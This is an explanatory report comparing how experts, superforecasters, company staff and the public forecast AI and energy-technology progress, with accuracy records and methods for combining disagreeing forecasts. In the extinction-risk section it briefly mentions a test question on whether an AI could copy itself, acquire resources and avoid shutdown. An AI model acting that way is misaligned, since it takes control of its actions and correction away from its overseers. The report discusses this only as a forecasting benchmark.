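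| Median forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The 2050 date assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. On the assumption that it would happen, the median expert put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. An expert with these views sees a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%). The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the chance under the assumption is 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%).

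The three-year difference between experts and superforecasters is much smaller than either group's uncertainty. The median expert's middle range runs from 2039 to 2065. Still, superforecasters gave the earlier dates this time, although they had been the more cautious group in 2025.

Such a reversal could come from a change in who answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that a combined forecast may change only because different people are forecasting. LEAP can rule this out for one question, which the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between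 the two groups. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Among these groups, expecting more progress went together with welcoming it. In the spring 2026 survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate group of AI experts, found a wider split. According to the AI Index, 73% of experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Experts and the public agreed on some harms. About two-thirds of each group on LEAP expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with half of the superforecasters.

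### Company leaders and their staff

The leaders of the top AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than any of these groups. LEAP compared this with its experts' views by describing scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. The rapid scenario came closest to what the leaders expect. On average, the experts gave it a 23% chance and gave the slow scenario 28%.

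The question was about how LEAP's own panellists would judge matters in 2030, so these percentages are not quite probabilities of the scenarios themselves. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid could honestly answer 25% for the rapid scenario. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists also had to choose among the three scenarios even if none seemed right. The experts clearly expect slower progress than the leaders do, but the 23% is a poor measure of how likely they think the leaders are to be right.

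Company leaders speak in public, where a bold forecast can attract investors or staff, so an internal poll gives a better idea of what people inside a company believe. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, with American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026. The table also uses figures from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

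| Belief or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study as a professional would | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to carry out research by itself by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

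The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to AI explained the gap, the groups should also have disagreed about the present. That is reasonable, but they may have reached equal percentages in different ways, with staff judging current systems from long experience and some of the public guessing from headlines. The groups also differed on one aspect of the present, as staff reported saving much more time than the public did.

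Some of the gap between American workers and Anthropic staff reflects the kind of work they do, because AI can take over more of a programmer's job than a roofer's. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and those among them who used AI regularly expected 40%. Comparing Anthropic staff with these regular users instead of the average American worker narrows the gap from 47 percentage points to 35, and the remainder needs another explanation.

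Staff have a clear commercial stake, as TecnoAndroid notes, because their employer's value depends on what people expect AI to do. They also try out models before the public can, and people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work there. The poll cannot separate these influences. Commercial interest does not obviously explain all the answers, though. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the study, most staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, about three times its current level. Their answers implied a median economic growth rate of 17.1% for that year, compared with 5.4% for American adults. The American economy grew by 2.2% the year before the poll, less than half of even the lower figure.

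Working with advanced AI does not always make people optimistic. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated that it had doubled the value by March 2026 and forecast a 2.5-fold rise by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff, like Anthropic's, know the technology well, but they spend their time checking claims about it.

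The Anthropic results seem to conflict with the tiny differences between industry and academia in LEAP and in the 2023 survey. The most likely reason is that "industry" covers many employers. It includes both engineers who use AI to sort parcels and those who train the newest models, and the second group is a small minority. Neither comparison shows how far staff at the leading laboratories differ from academics who study the same systems, because Sacher and colleagues did not include outside AI researchers. A survey that put Anthropic's questions to academic specialists would measure that difference.

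### The chance of extinction

Forecasts of the risk that AI will destroy humanity differ by orders of magnitude. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were specialists in the subject who were concerned about the risk, and 11 were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause humanity's extinction or irreversible collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median was 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

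This was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants discussed the arguments over several weeks and looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to one such question to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

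The gap was much smaller when the forecasts covered a longer period and a broader set of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come and how severe it might be.

The organisers had picked people with opposing views, so the 170-fold ratio does not describe specialists and superforecasters in general. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did not select participants this way. Its AI specialists gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and its superforecasters gave 0.38%, about an eightfold difference. The specialists who joined may still have been unusually worried. The much larger survey by Grace and colleagues found a similar median of 5%, but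 its question had no time limit and also counted permanent disempowerment.

### Which group came closer

The tournament also provides the best test of accuracy, because its 169 specialists and superforecasters also made forecasts about nearer events. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

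| AI question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the specialists assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes. The four results were far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. Treated as a single test, they favour the specialists by only two or three to one, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

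The specialists' advantage may have come from a tendency to expect fast progress. In the same tournament, climate technology specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kg in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A tendency among specialists to expect more progress in their own field would explain all of these results, but they do not prove that either group was merely optimistic, because the AI and climate specialists were different people.

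Across the 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their average score would rank near the bottom 3% of the tournament's participants. Individual specialists and superforecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The forecasters who were more accurate in the short term were as worried about extinction as the others, so their accuracy did not help settle the disagreement about that risk.

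Later forecasts have also mostly been too slow. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, AI researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years. Less than three years later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

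LEAP's experts were no more accurate. They expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts also forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers in 2030, while the public forecast 50%. Both forecasts look far too low, because GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

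In 2025, the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved at the time. AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implies only about a 5% chance of such a result by November 2026. A quarter of the experts gave a chance below 30% by 2040, which implies less than 3% by November 2026 on the same assumption.

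These examples exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, because a milestone expected in 2030 or 2040 can be checked in 2026 only if it arrives early. AI researchers have sometimes expected progress too soon. Later respondents predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues first asked about in 2016, which suggests that some had not arrived as quickly as the first group expected.

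Questions with a fixed date avoid this distortion. The three test-score questions in the 2022 tournament had fixed dates, and without the Olympiad the specialists' average probability was 30% and the superforecasters' was 12%, so the conclusion holds. LEAP's question about the longest software task at the end of 2026 also had a fixed date. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

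Superforecasters gave the earliest date for a related milestone, AI completing eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, and their forecast may turn out to be the closest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reports that the length of tasks AI can complete 50% of the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the length it can complete 80% of the time grew as fast after May, it passed eight hours around October 2026, more than a year before the superforecasters' date, about four years before the experts' and more than ten years before the public's.

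Nobody has yet scored forecasts by company staff and leaders in the same way. The leaders' dates for human-level AI run to 2029, and Anthropic's staff poll is only from August 2026. The poll's first forecast that can be checked is for the end of 2027, by which time about 90% of the staff expect AI to be able to do research by itself.

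## What explains the differences between groups

Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI than the American public does, and it is too early to say which group is right. In some of the other comparisons the outcome is already known, and the people who work most closely with the subject were not always more accurate.

| Case | Groups | Gap | Outcome known? | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind, 2015 survey | Leading experts and others | 35% and 29% cost reduction by 2030 | Up to 2019 | Leading experts |
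| Offshore wind, 2015 survey | Manufacturers and developers | 9% and 36% reduction by 2030 | Up to 2019 | No clear link with employer |
| Offshore wind, 2020 survey | Manufacturers and developers | 43% and 28% reduction by 2035 | Not yet | – |
| Nuclear power | Industry and academia | Industry expected 37% higher costs | One American plant | Industry |
| Solar power | Industry and academia | No clear gap | Largely | Neither; both were far too pessimistic |
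| German technology foresight | Self-rated top experts and others | Top experts expected innovations sooner | About half | Unclear, but top experts were wrong more often than right |
| Yen–dollar rate | Exporters and trading companies | Exporters expected a yen 2.7% weaker in six months | Yes | Trading companies |
| Advice on shares | Underwriters' analysts and others | 80% and 61% advised buying | Yes | Other analysts on new companies; no difference on established ones |
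| Climate damage | Natural scientists and economists | Scientists expected nine times the loss in one survey, 1.4 times in another | No | – |
| Effort in a key-pressing task | Senior and junior academics | No clear gap in accuracy | Yes | About equal |
| AI milestones, 2022 tournament | Specialists and superforecasters | 25% and 10% average probability for what happened | Four questions | Specialists |
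| Hydrogen, 2022 tournament | Climate technology specialists and superforecasters | $3.50 and $4.50 per kg in 2024 | Yes | Superforecasters |
| AI in 2030 | Anthropic staff and American adults | 91% and 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | Not yet | – |

### Better information, or a lean in the right direction

Groups with more expertise did not always forecast more accurately. Leading experts on offshore wind, industry experts on nuclear power and AI specialists were more accurate than their comparison groups, but exporters and climate technology specialists were less accurate than theirs.

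In all five of these cases, both groups erred in the same direction. The more optimistic group was closer on offshore wind and AI, the more pessimistic group was closer on nuclear reactors and hydrogen, and the firms that leaned towards a strong yen were closer on the exchange rate. A fixed habit of optimism or pessimism would explain each result as well as superior knowledge would.

Outcomes that surprise forecasters in both directions would help show whether specialists differ from generalists because of knowledge or habitual optimism. Suppose both groups forecast ten costs, of which five turn out higher than everyone expected and five lower. Specialists who were just habitual optimists would be more accurate than generalists on the five lower costs and less accurate on the other five, while specialists with better knowledge would be more accurate on most of the ten. The 2022 tournament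 was the closest to such a test, and specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over its 38 questions. That result seems to fit habit better than knowledge, although specialists' good records in some fields could have cancelled out bad ones in others.

People who work close to a subject do not always have the information they need to forecast it. When 561 farm advisers, students and economists predicted how much risk European farmers would accept, an international group of experimental economists was the most accurate. The advisers knew farmers better, but the economists probably knew more about how people behave when researchers measure their attitude to risk.

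### How unbiased people can form an optimistic profession

AI Impacts points out that a field can become optimistic even if its members' judgement was never biased, because people whose random errors are on the hopeful side are more likely to join. Suppose a technology will take 20 years to arrive. A thousand graduates estimate the wait, and their errors cancel out, so their average is exactly 20 years. Graduates with shorter estimates are more likely to enter the field, so the average among those who enter tends to be below 20 years.

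| Expected wait | Graduates | Share who enter | Enter the field | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 15 years | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| 20 years | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 25 years | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| 30 years | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| **Average wait expected** | **20 years** | | **16.7 years** | **21.4 years** |

The 300 people in the field expect the technology in 16.7 years on average, almost five years sooner than the 700 outside it, even though nobody in this example has learned anything, engaged in wishful thinking or lied. If only the 300 most hopeful graduates had entered, the field's average would be 11.7 years. If the graduates' estimates had been half as spread out, with the same shares entering, it would be 18.3 years. Selection should therefore matter most where informed people disagree widely, as they do about AI. Learning on the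 job would reduce this effect. If experience moved everyone in the field halfway to the truth, their average would rise from 16.7 to 18.3 years.

Selection can also make people too optimistic about whatever they choose. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that a rational person who picks the option that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers failed to allow for this and were too optimistic about what they had chosen. The excess optimism exists before the choice if selection causes it, but appears afterwards if people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen.

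Selection probably accounts for part of the optimism among researchers on artificial general intelligence. Grace found that about 85% of them expected human-level AI sooner than the median researcher in the rest of the field did, and thinks it is hard to imagine that selection played no part. To explain all of the optimism, selection would have to be stronger than in the table, where 60% of entrants are more optimistic than the median person who stayed out. Grace also considered whether the researchers knew more or were too hopeful about their own projects. Each explanation should produce a slightly different spread of predicted dates, but all three fitted the data roughly equally well.

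People who volunteer predictions in public are also a selected group. As slight evidence, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* cites a 1973 poll in which 46 of 63 experts thought AI at the level of an adult human was at least 50 years away.

Self-selection does not explain the results of the nuclear surveys. People who join the nuclear industry presumably believe in it, yet they expected higher costs than academics did. Academics also choose their subjects, so self-selection predicts only that both groups will be more optimistic than outsiders. It also fits poorly with the wind manufacturers' reversal between 2015 and 2020, because career choices do not change that fast, although different people may have answered each time.

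### Wishful thinking when the stakes are random

Real exporters differ from real importers in many ways besides what they hope for. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, removed those differences by assigning stakes at random. Oxford students, 145 in all, predicted a later price from charts of past prices labelled as wheat prices. "Farmers" earned more if the later price was high, and "bakers" if it was low. Both also earned a bonus for accuracy, and their predictions could not affect the price.

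Students in the role of farmers predicted higher prices than those in the role of bakers, and a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 2 of 10,000 experiments. The real gap in beliefs may have been larger, because a cautious farmer had a reason to predict a low price. The accuracy bonus would then make up for the loss if the price fell. Students who were more confident in their predictions, and those who thought financial markets were predictable, leaned further towards their own interest, so the students were not simply naming the price they wanted.

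Earlier experiments with a mock lawsuit had found a similar bias: people who played plaintiffs predicted larger awards than those who played defendants. But the plaintiffs may just have remembered the arguments for their own side better. Similarly, a company's staff see more evidence about their own products than about rival ones. The farmers and bakers all saw the same charts, so the amount of evidence cannot explain their disagreement.

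The students' forecasts were more biased toward the outcome they wanted on charts they found harder to predict. If experts behave the same way, their bias should grow the further ahead they forecast. The Japanese exporters' forecasts fit this pattern well. Uncertainty about an exchange rate grows roughly with the square root of time, so their bias of 0.65% at one month should grow to about 1.1% at three months and 1.6% at six. It was actually 1.3% and 1.8%. The wind manufacturers' forecasts do not fit, because their disagreement with developers almost disappeared in the forecasts for 2050, the most uncertain date.

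Some groups also expect things they presumably do not want. AI specialists gave human extinction a higher probability than superforecasters did, and natural scientists expected more damage from warming than economists did. *Modelos económicos del optimismo*, a review by Caballero and López-Pérez, finds abundant evidence that preferences shape beliefs, but mixed or negative support for the detailed predictions of economists' models of optimism. Wishful thinking exists, but finding it in one group does little to show how strongly it affects another.

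### Forecasts that nobody can check, and questions that people read differently

People who bias their forecasts on purpose should do so most where they are least likely to be caught. The underwriters' analysts fit this pattern. They differed little from other analysts on next year's profits, which anyone can check, but a great deal on whether to buy. The manufacturers and developers in the wind survey did not fit it, because they differed least about 2050, a date for which nobody could hold them to account for decades. They were 7 percentage points apart on offshore costs in 2020, 27 points on 2030 and 4 points on 2050.

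Official growth forecasts show why it is hard to explain a bias that grows as forecasts look further ahead. The Flossbach von Storch Research Institute (2019), which belongs to a German asset manager, compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2012–2018 with actual growth. The IMF's forecasts were too optimistic for most of the economies examined, though not for Germany, and the errors were larger for longer-range forecasts. Governments' own forecasts were also too high. Officials who want to flatter a government can do so more safely when forecasting a distant year, but honest officials also have more room for wishful thinking about distant years. A single period of slow growth would also make all these forecasters look optimistic.

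If groups disagree because they read a question differently, fixing the definitions should bring their forecasts closer together. The climate and wind surveys are weak tests of this because the later surveys changed both the instructions and the mix of respondents.

Misreading the question cannot explain the disagreement about the yen, because an exchange rate on a given date has only one meaning. Researchers could test whether misreading contributes to a gap between groups by randomly giving members of each group either a vague or a precise version of a question, then comparing the gap under each version. The AI surveys randomly varied the wording, but they measured its effect on the overall forecast, not on the gap between groups.

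### Why firms looked cautious about offshore wind and optimistic elsewhere

In 2015, wind turbine manufacturers expected unusually small cost savings in offshore wind. In Tichy's study of the Austrian foresight survey, however, business experts were more optimistic than academics and officials, and staff at an AI company were also more optimistic than the public. All three industry groups worked for firms that stood to gain if their technology did well, so a commercial stake alone cannot explain why the manufacturers leaned towards pessimism while the other two leaned towards optimism.

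Chance is the best-supported explanation for the wind result, which came from 12 people and reversed among nine people five years later. *Firms' Optimism and Pessimism* found that between 6% and 34% of West German manufacturing firms, depending on the method, systematically overpredicted or underpredicted their own production for the next quarter. If every firm is equally likely to lean towards caution or optimism, the chance that at least nine of 12 people are cautious is 7% when they answer independently. If the 12 come from four firms, three from each, and colleagues always agree, the chance rises to 31%.

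Industry experts were also more pessimistic than academics in the nuclear surveys, and they outnumbered the wind manufacturers, so chance is a poor explanation for that difference. Even if the wind manufacturers' answers were due to chance, some real caution in industry remains to be explained.

People who build things may be cautious because they know what goes wrong. Some details of the 2015 survey support this. Even for onshore wind, where manufacturers forecast about the same total saving as everyone else, they expected less improvement in capital cost, operating cost (down 4% against 9% for the full sample), output (up 8% against 10%) and project life (up 5% against 10%). Putting their median for each input into the LCOE formula gives a saving of 12%, about half the 23% they forecast. The same calculation for all respondents gives 22%, close to their forecast of 24%. Each median was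 taken separately, so these results only hint at caution about engineering.

Other evidence counts against this explanation. In 2020, Wiser and colleagues found that manufacturers and developers both expected larger offshore turbines than the other respondents did. Business experts in the foresight survey also knew about production, yet they were optimistic. Any information that wind manufacturers gained from being close to production misled them. Tables published by Wiser and colleagues show that the manufacturers expected offshore costs to fall 4% by 2020 and saw only a one-in-ten chance of a fall greater than 7%, but costs had fallen by at least 28% by 2019.

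The manufacturers' forecast for 2030, about $209 per MWh in 2025 dollars, also looks much too high. NREL, an American government laboratory, notes that developers have reported significant cost increases since 2021. But even the American average for 2025, $141, would have to rise by nearly half to reach the manufacturers' figure.

A more speculative explanation is that manufacturers fear lower prices. Part of a developer's cost is a manufacturer's revenue, so their interests may differ even though both want more wind farms. A manufacturer might also avoid forecasting a low price that customers could later demand. The two could also agree about technology and still give different forecasts. Suppose a turbine costs $1,000 to make and sells for $1,100, and both expect the production cost to fall to $800. A manufacturer who expects to sell it for $1,000 forecasts a 9% saving for the buyer, while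 a developer who expects competition to force the price down to $820 forecasts 25%.

Turbine makers' later financial troubles make this plausible. The Energy Transitions Commission (2024), a group that studies the move to low-carbon energy, reports that turbine makers raised prices to make up for low or negative profits since 2019. This shows that profit margins affect the price of wind power, but not that margins affected anyone's survey answers. A commercial stake also doesn't explain why manufacturers' total forecasts for onshore wind were not cautious.

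The need to raise money and hire staff could push firms the other way. A young AI company needs investors and recruits to believe that its product will soon be much better, while an established turbine maker needs customers to order now. This would explain both directions, but it remains conjecture for AI companies. Nobody has shown that their leaders expect less in private than they forecast in public, and the staff poll did not test whether people answered with investors in mind.

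The time horizon doesn't fully explain the differences between groups. Firms might be cautious about the next few years, because they know which products are coming, and hopeful about the distant future. The manufacturers' 2015 offshore forecasts followed this pattern. But Anthropic's staff were far more optimistic than the public even about 2027, and the top experts in the German foresight survey were especially optimistic about innovations expected in the short and medium term.

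People in industry may also project their recent experience forward. Offshore wind had become more expensive for much of the period before 2015, and Wiser and colleagues suggest that this made their respondents' forecasts for it more conservative than other published ones. By 2020 costs had fallen steeply, and manufacturers had become more optimistic than developers. Nuclear companies had seen projects run over budget, while AI staff had seen each model improve on the last. This explanation fits more of the cases than the others do, but such a pattern is easy to find once the results are known. It also doesn't explain why wind developers were optimistic in 2015 despite having experienced the same cost increases.

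### Designs that could separate the explanations

Paying people for accuracy should shrink a gap between groups if it comes from careless or insincere answers, but not if it comes from sincere belief. Mayraz tested this by varying the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5. According to one economic theory, people hold hopeful beliefs because they enjoy them, and hold them less strongly when mistakes cost them more money. The theory predicts that a bonus five times as large would reduce the gap between farmers and bakers to a fifth of its size, but the gap did not shrink.

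Payment did help in an experiment before Argentina's 2023 election. Researchers asked 1,162 people how the economy would perform under different candidates, and rewards for accuracy narrowed the gap between those forecasts. Information about the current economy did not narrow it, although it made the forecasts less scattered. The results may differ because some voters knowingly favoured their candidate in their forecasts, while the farmers and bakers believed what they said. Rewards would be hard to use with experts forecasting as far ahead as 2050, because they would have to wait until then for a bonus. Organisers could pay for forecasts two or three years ahead, but people's biases may be different over such a short period.

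Comparing private with public forecasts would test more directly whether experts answer strategically. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, a paper on why forecasts for public works go wrong, gives both honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation as causes. Records of actual projects cannot separate the two on their own, because a planner who believes a tram line will be cheap submits the same budget as one who says so to win approval. Researchers could instead tell a random half of a survey's respondents that their answers will appear under their names, and promise the rest anonymity. If manufacturers' answers differ between the two halves and academics' do not, manufacturers probably have something to gain from what they say in public.

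Such a study would need many more manufacturers than either wind survey had. Suppose individual forecasts of a cost reduction typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, and publicity changes them by 5. The study would need about 140 manufacturers in each half to detect that change four times out of five. It would need only about 30 if it asked the same people twice and their two answers were closely related (a correlation of 0.8), but respondents might remember their first answer and repeat it.

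Following people who change employer could separate selection from the effects of the job. Suppose engineers move from a turbine manufacturer to a developer. If selection caused the gap, they would already have forecast like developers before they moved. If a commercial stake caused it, their forecasts should change soon after the move, because their interests change then. If new information caused it, their forecasts should change more gradually, and the engineers should retain that information if they later move back. The two wind surveys shared some respondents, but probably too few changed groups for such a comparison.

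Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship*, followed people as they became self-employed and compared what they expected to happen to their finances with what then happened. Employees who later became self-employed overestimated their short-term finances by more than those who never did, which is evidence of selection. They became even more optimistic once they were self-employed, so the role itself seems to have increased their optimism. Better information is an unlikely cause of this increase, since their expectations became less accurate. Among the self-employed, those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than the others, after allowing for what each had earned as an employee.

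Dawson and colleagues point out that earlier research usually could not separate the two effects because it observed people only once. Their own study may not fully separate them either, because people choose when to leave a job and may do so when they feel most hopeful. The study also measured optimism about people's own money, and experts may judge a whole industry's prospects with more detachment than their own.

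## How to combine forecasts when groups disagree

Organisers who want a single forecast must decide how much weight to give each group, and few can wait for experiments that explain why the groups disagree. Many unknowingly make this decision when they choose whom to invite.

### The mix of respondents is already a weighting

In the 2015 wind survey, the median forecast for the fall in offshore costs by 2030 was 9% among manufacturers and 36% among developers. If we treat those medians as group averages, a panel of 10 manufacturers and 30 developers would forecast a fall of about 29% when each person has equal weight ((10 × 9 + 30 × 36) ÷ 40), but 22.5% when each group does.

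From the survey's baseline of $169 per MWh, those reductions give prices of about $120 and $131. Given the same answers, a government that would support offshore wind only at an expected price below $125 would go ahead if it weighted each person equally, but not if it weighted each group equally.

Small details of recruitment also affect how much weight each group gets. Wiser and colleagues accepted joint answers to their survey. Five people at the energy company Iberdrola submitted one answer together, while seven people at Siemens answered separately, so Siemens had seven times as much weight as Iberdrola.

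### Why 20 people can count as three

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. People who share an employer, training and sources tend to err in the same direction, so less cancels. The effective number of forecasters is the number of fully independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three. Recruiting thousands more people from the same group would not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

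A panel drawn from several groups can be more accurate than a larger panel drawn from one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups. Two people from each of four groups then count as about six independent forecasters, while 20 people from a single group count as about three. Different groups usually share some errors, so the advantage is usually smaller in practice. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, note that a less expert panel with independent errors can be more accurate than a more expert panel whose members make similar errors.

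On the same assumptions, the 10 manufacturers count as 2.7 independent forecasters and the 30 developers as 3.1. If neither group is biased, the most accurate weights are proportional to these numbers and give a forecast of 23.4%, close to the result of weighting the groups equally. If errors were also independent within groups, the most accurate weights would be proportional to the number of people, and the forecast would be 29%. Choosing between weighting by number of people and weighting groups equally is therefore partly a guess about how similar the errors of people in the same group are.

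Averaging cannot remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a shared bias makes every forecast 10 percentage points too low, and each person also makes an individual error of typically 15 points. One person's forecast is then typically off by 18 points, the average of 25 people by 10.4, and the average of 1,000 people by 10.0.

Combining groups' forecasts helps most when the outcome lies between them. If offshore costs fall 30%, the manufacturers miss by 21 points and the developers by 6, an average of 13.5, while the midpoint of their forecasts misses by 7.5. If costs fall 45%, more than either group forecast, the groups miss by 36 and 9 points, and the midpoint misses by 22.5, the same as their average miss.

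Specialists and superforecasters erred in the same direction on the AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament. On average, specialists had given what happened a 25% probability and superforecasters had given it 10%. Weighting the two groups equally would have produced a forecast of about 17%.

### Counting people or counting groups

The usual method gives each person's forecast equal weight, and it is hard to beat when nobody knows who the best forecasters are. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. Weights fitted to past results can also be unstable. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, cite research showing that equal weights vary less from sample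 to sample than weights estimated by regression.

Many people underrate simple averaging. Mannes and colleagues described a committee of five whose forecasts of film attendance were off by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. They asked 96 adults how far off the committee's average forecast would be, and 67 answered 30. If the five members' errors were independent and unbiased, the average forecast would be off by about 15 people.

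The main objection to giving each forecaster equal weight is that the group that is easiest to recruit dominates the forecast. Organisers can prevent this by averaging the answers within each group and then averaging the group results, so that each group has equal weight. The case for this method rests mainly on the arithmetic of correlated errors, since none of the studies described here tested it against outcomes.

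The weakness of giving each group equal weight is that someone has to define the groups. Wiser and colleagues merged nine types of organisation into five. Weighting those five equally gives an offshore reduction of 26% by 2030. Merging them into three groups (companies, researchers and everyone else) gives 28%, while using only two (manufacturers and everyone else) gives 19%. An organiser who saw the answers first could choose the grouping that produced the preferred forecast.

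Giving each group equal weight also magnifies chance differences in small groups. If the five groups counted equally, each of the 12 manufacturers would have had about three times the weight of each of the 38 researchers. The manufacturers' median differed by 34 points between the 2015 and 2020 surveys. A change that large would move the average of the five groups by 7 points, but the average of all 110 respondents by only 4.

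### Combining ranges as well as best guesses

Organisers who ask for ranges must also decide how to combine them. The simplest way is to average everyone's 10th percentiles, then their 50th and 90th. The alternative is to assign each outcome the average of the probabilities that individuals gave it. When groups disagree, the two methods produce very different ranges.

Manufacturers in the 2015 survey put the offshore cost reduction by 2030 between 0% and 32%, with a best guess of 9%. Developers put it between 12% and 53%, with a best guess of 36%. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 6% to 42%. Averaging the probabilities, with straight lines drawn between each group's three estimates, gives roughly 1% to 49%. The wider range allows for the possibility that one group is right and the other wrong.

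Averaging experts' percentiles often produces overconfident forecasts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports results for 33 expert panels that answered questions with known answers. In 18 of them, the averaged percentiles missed so often that they failed a standard statistical test of reliability.

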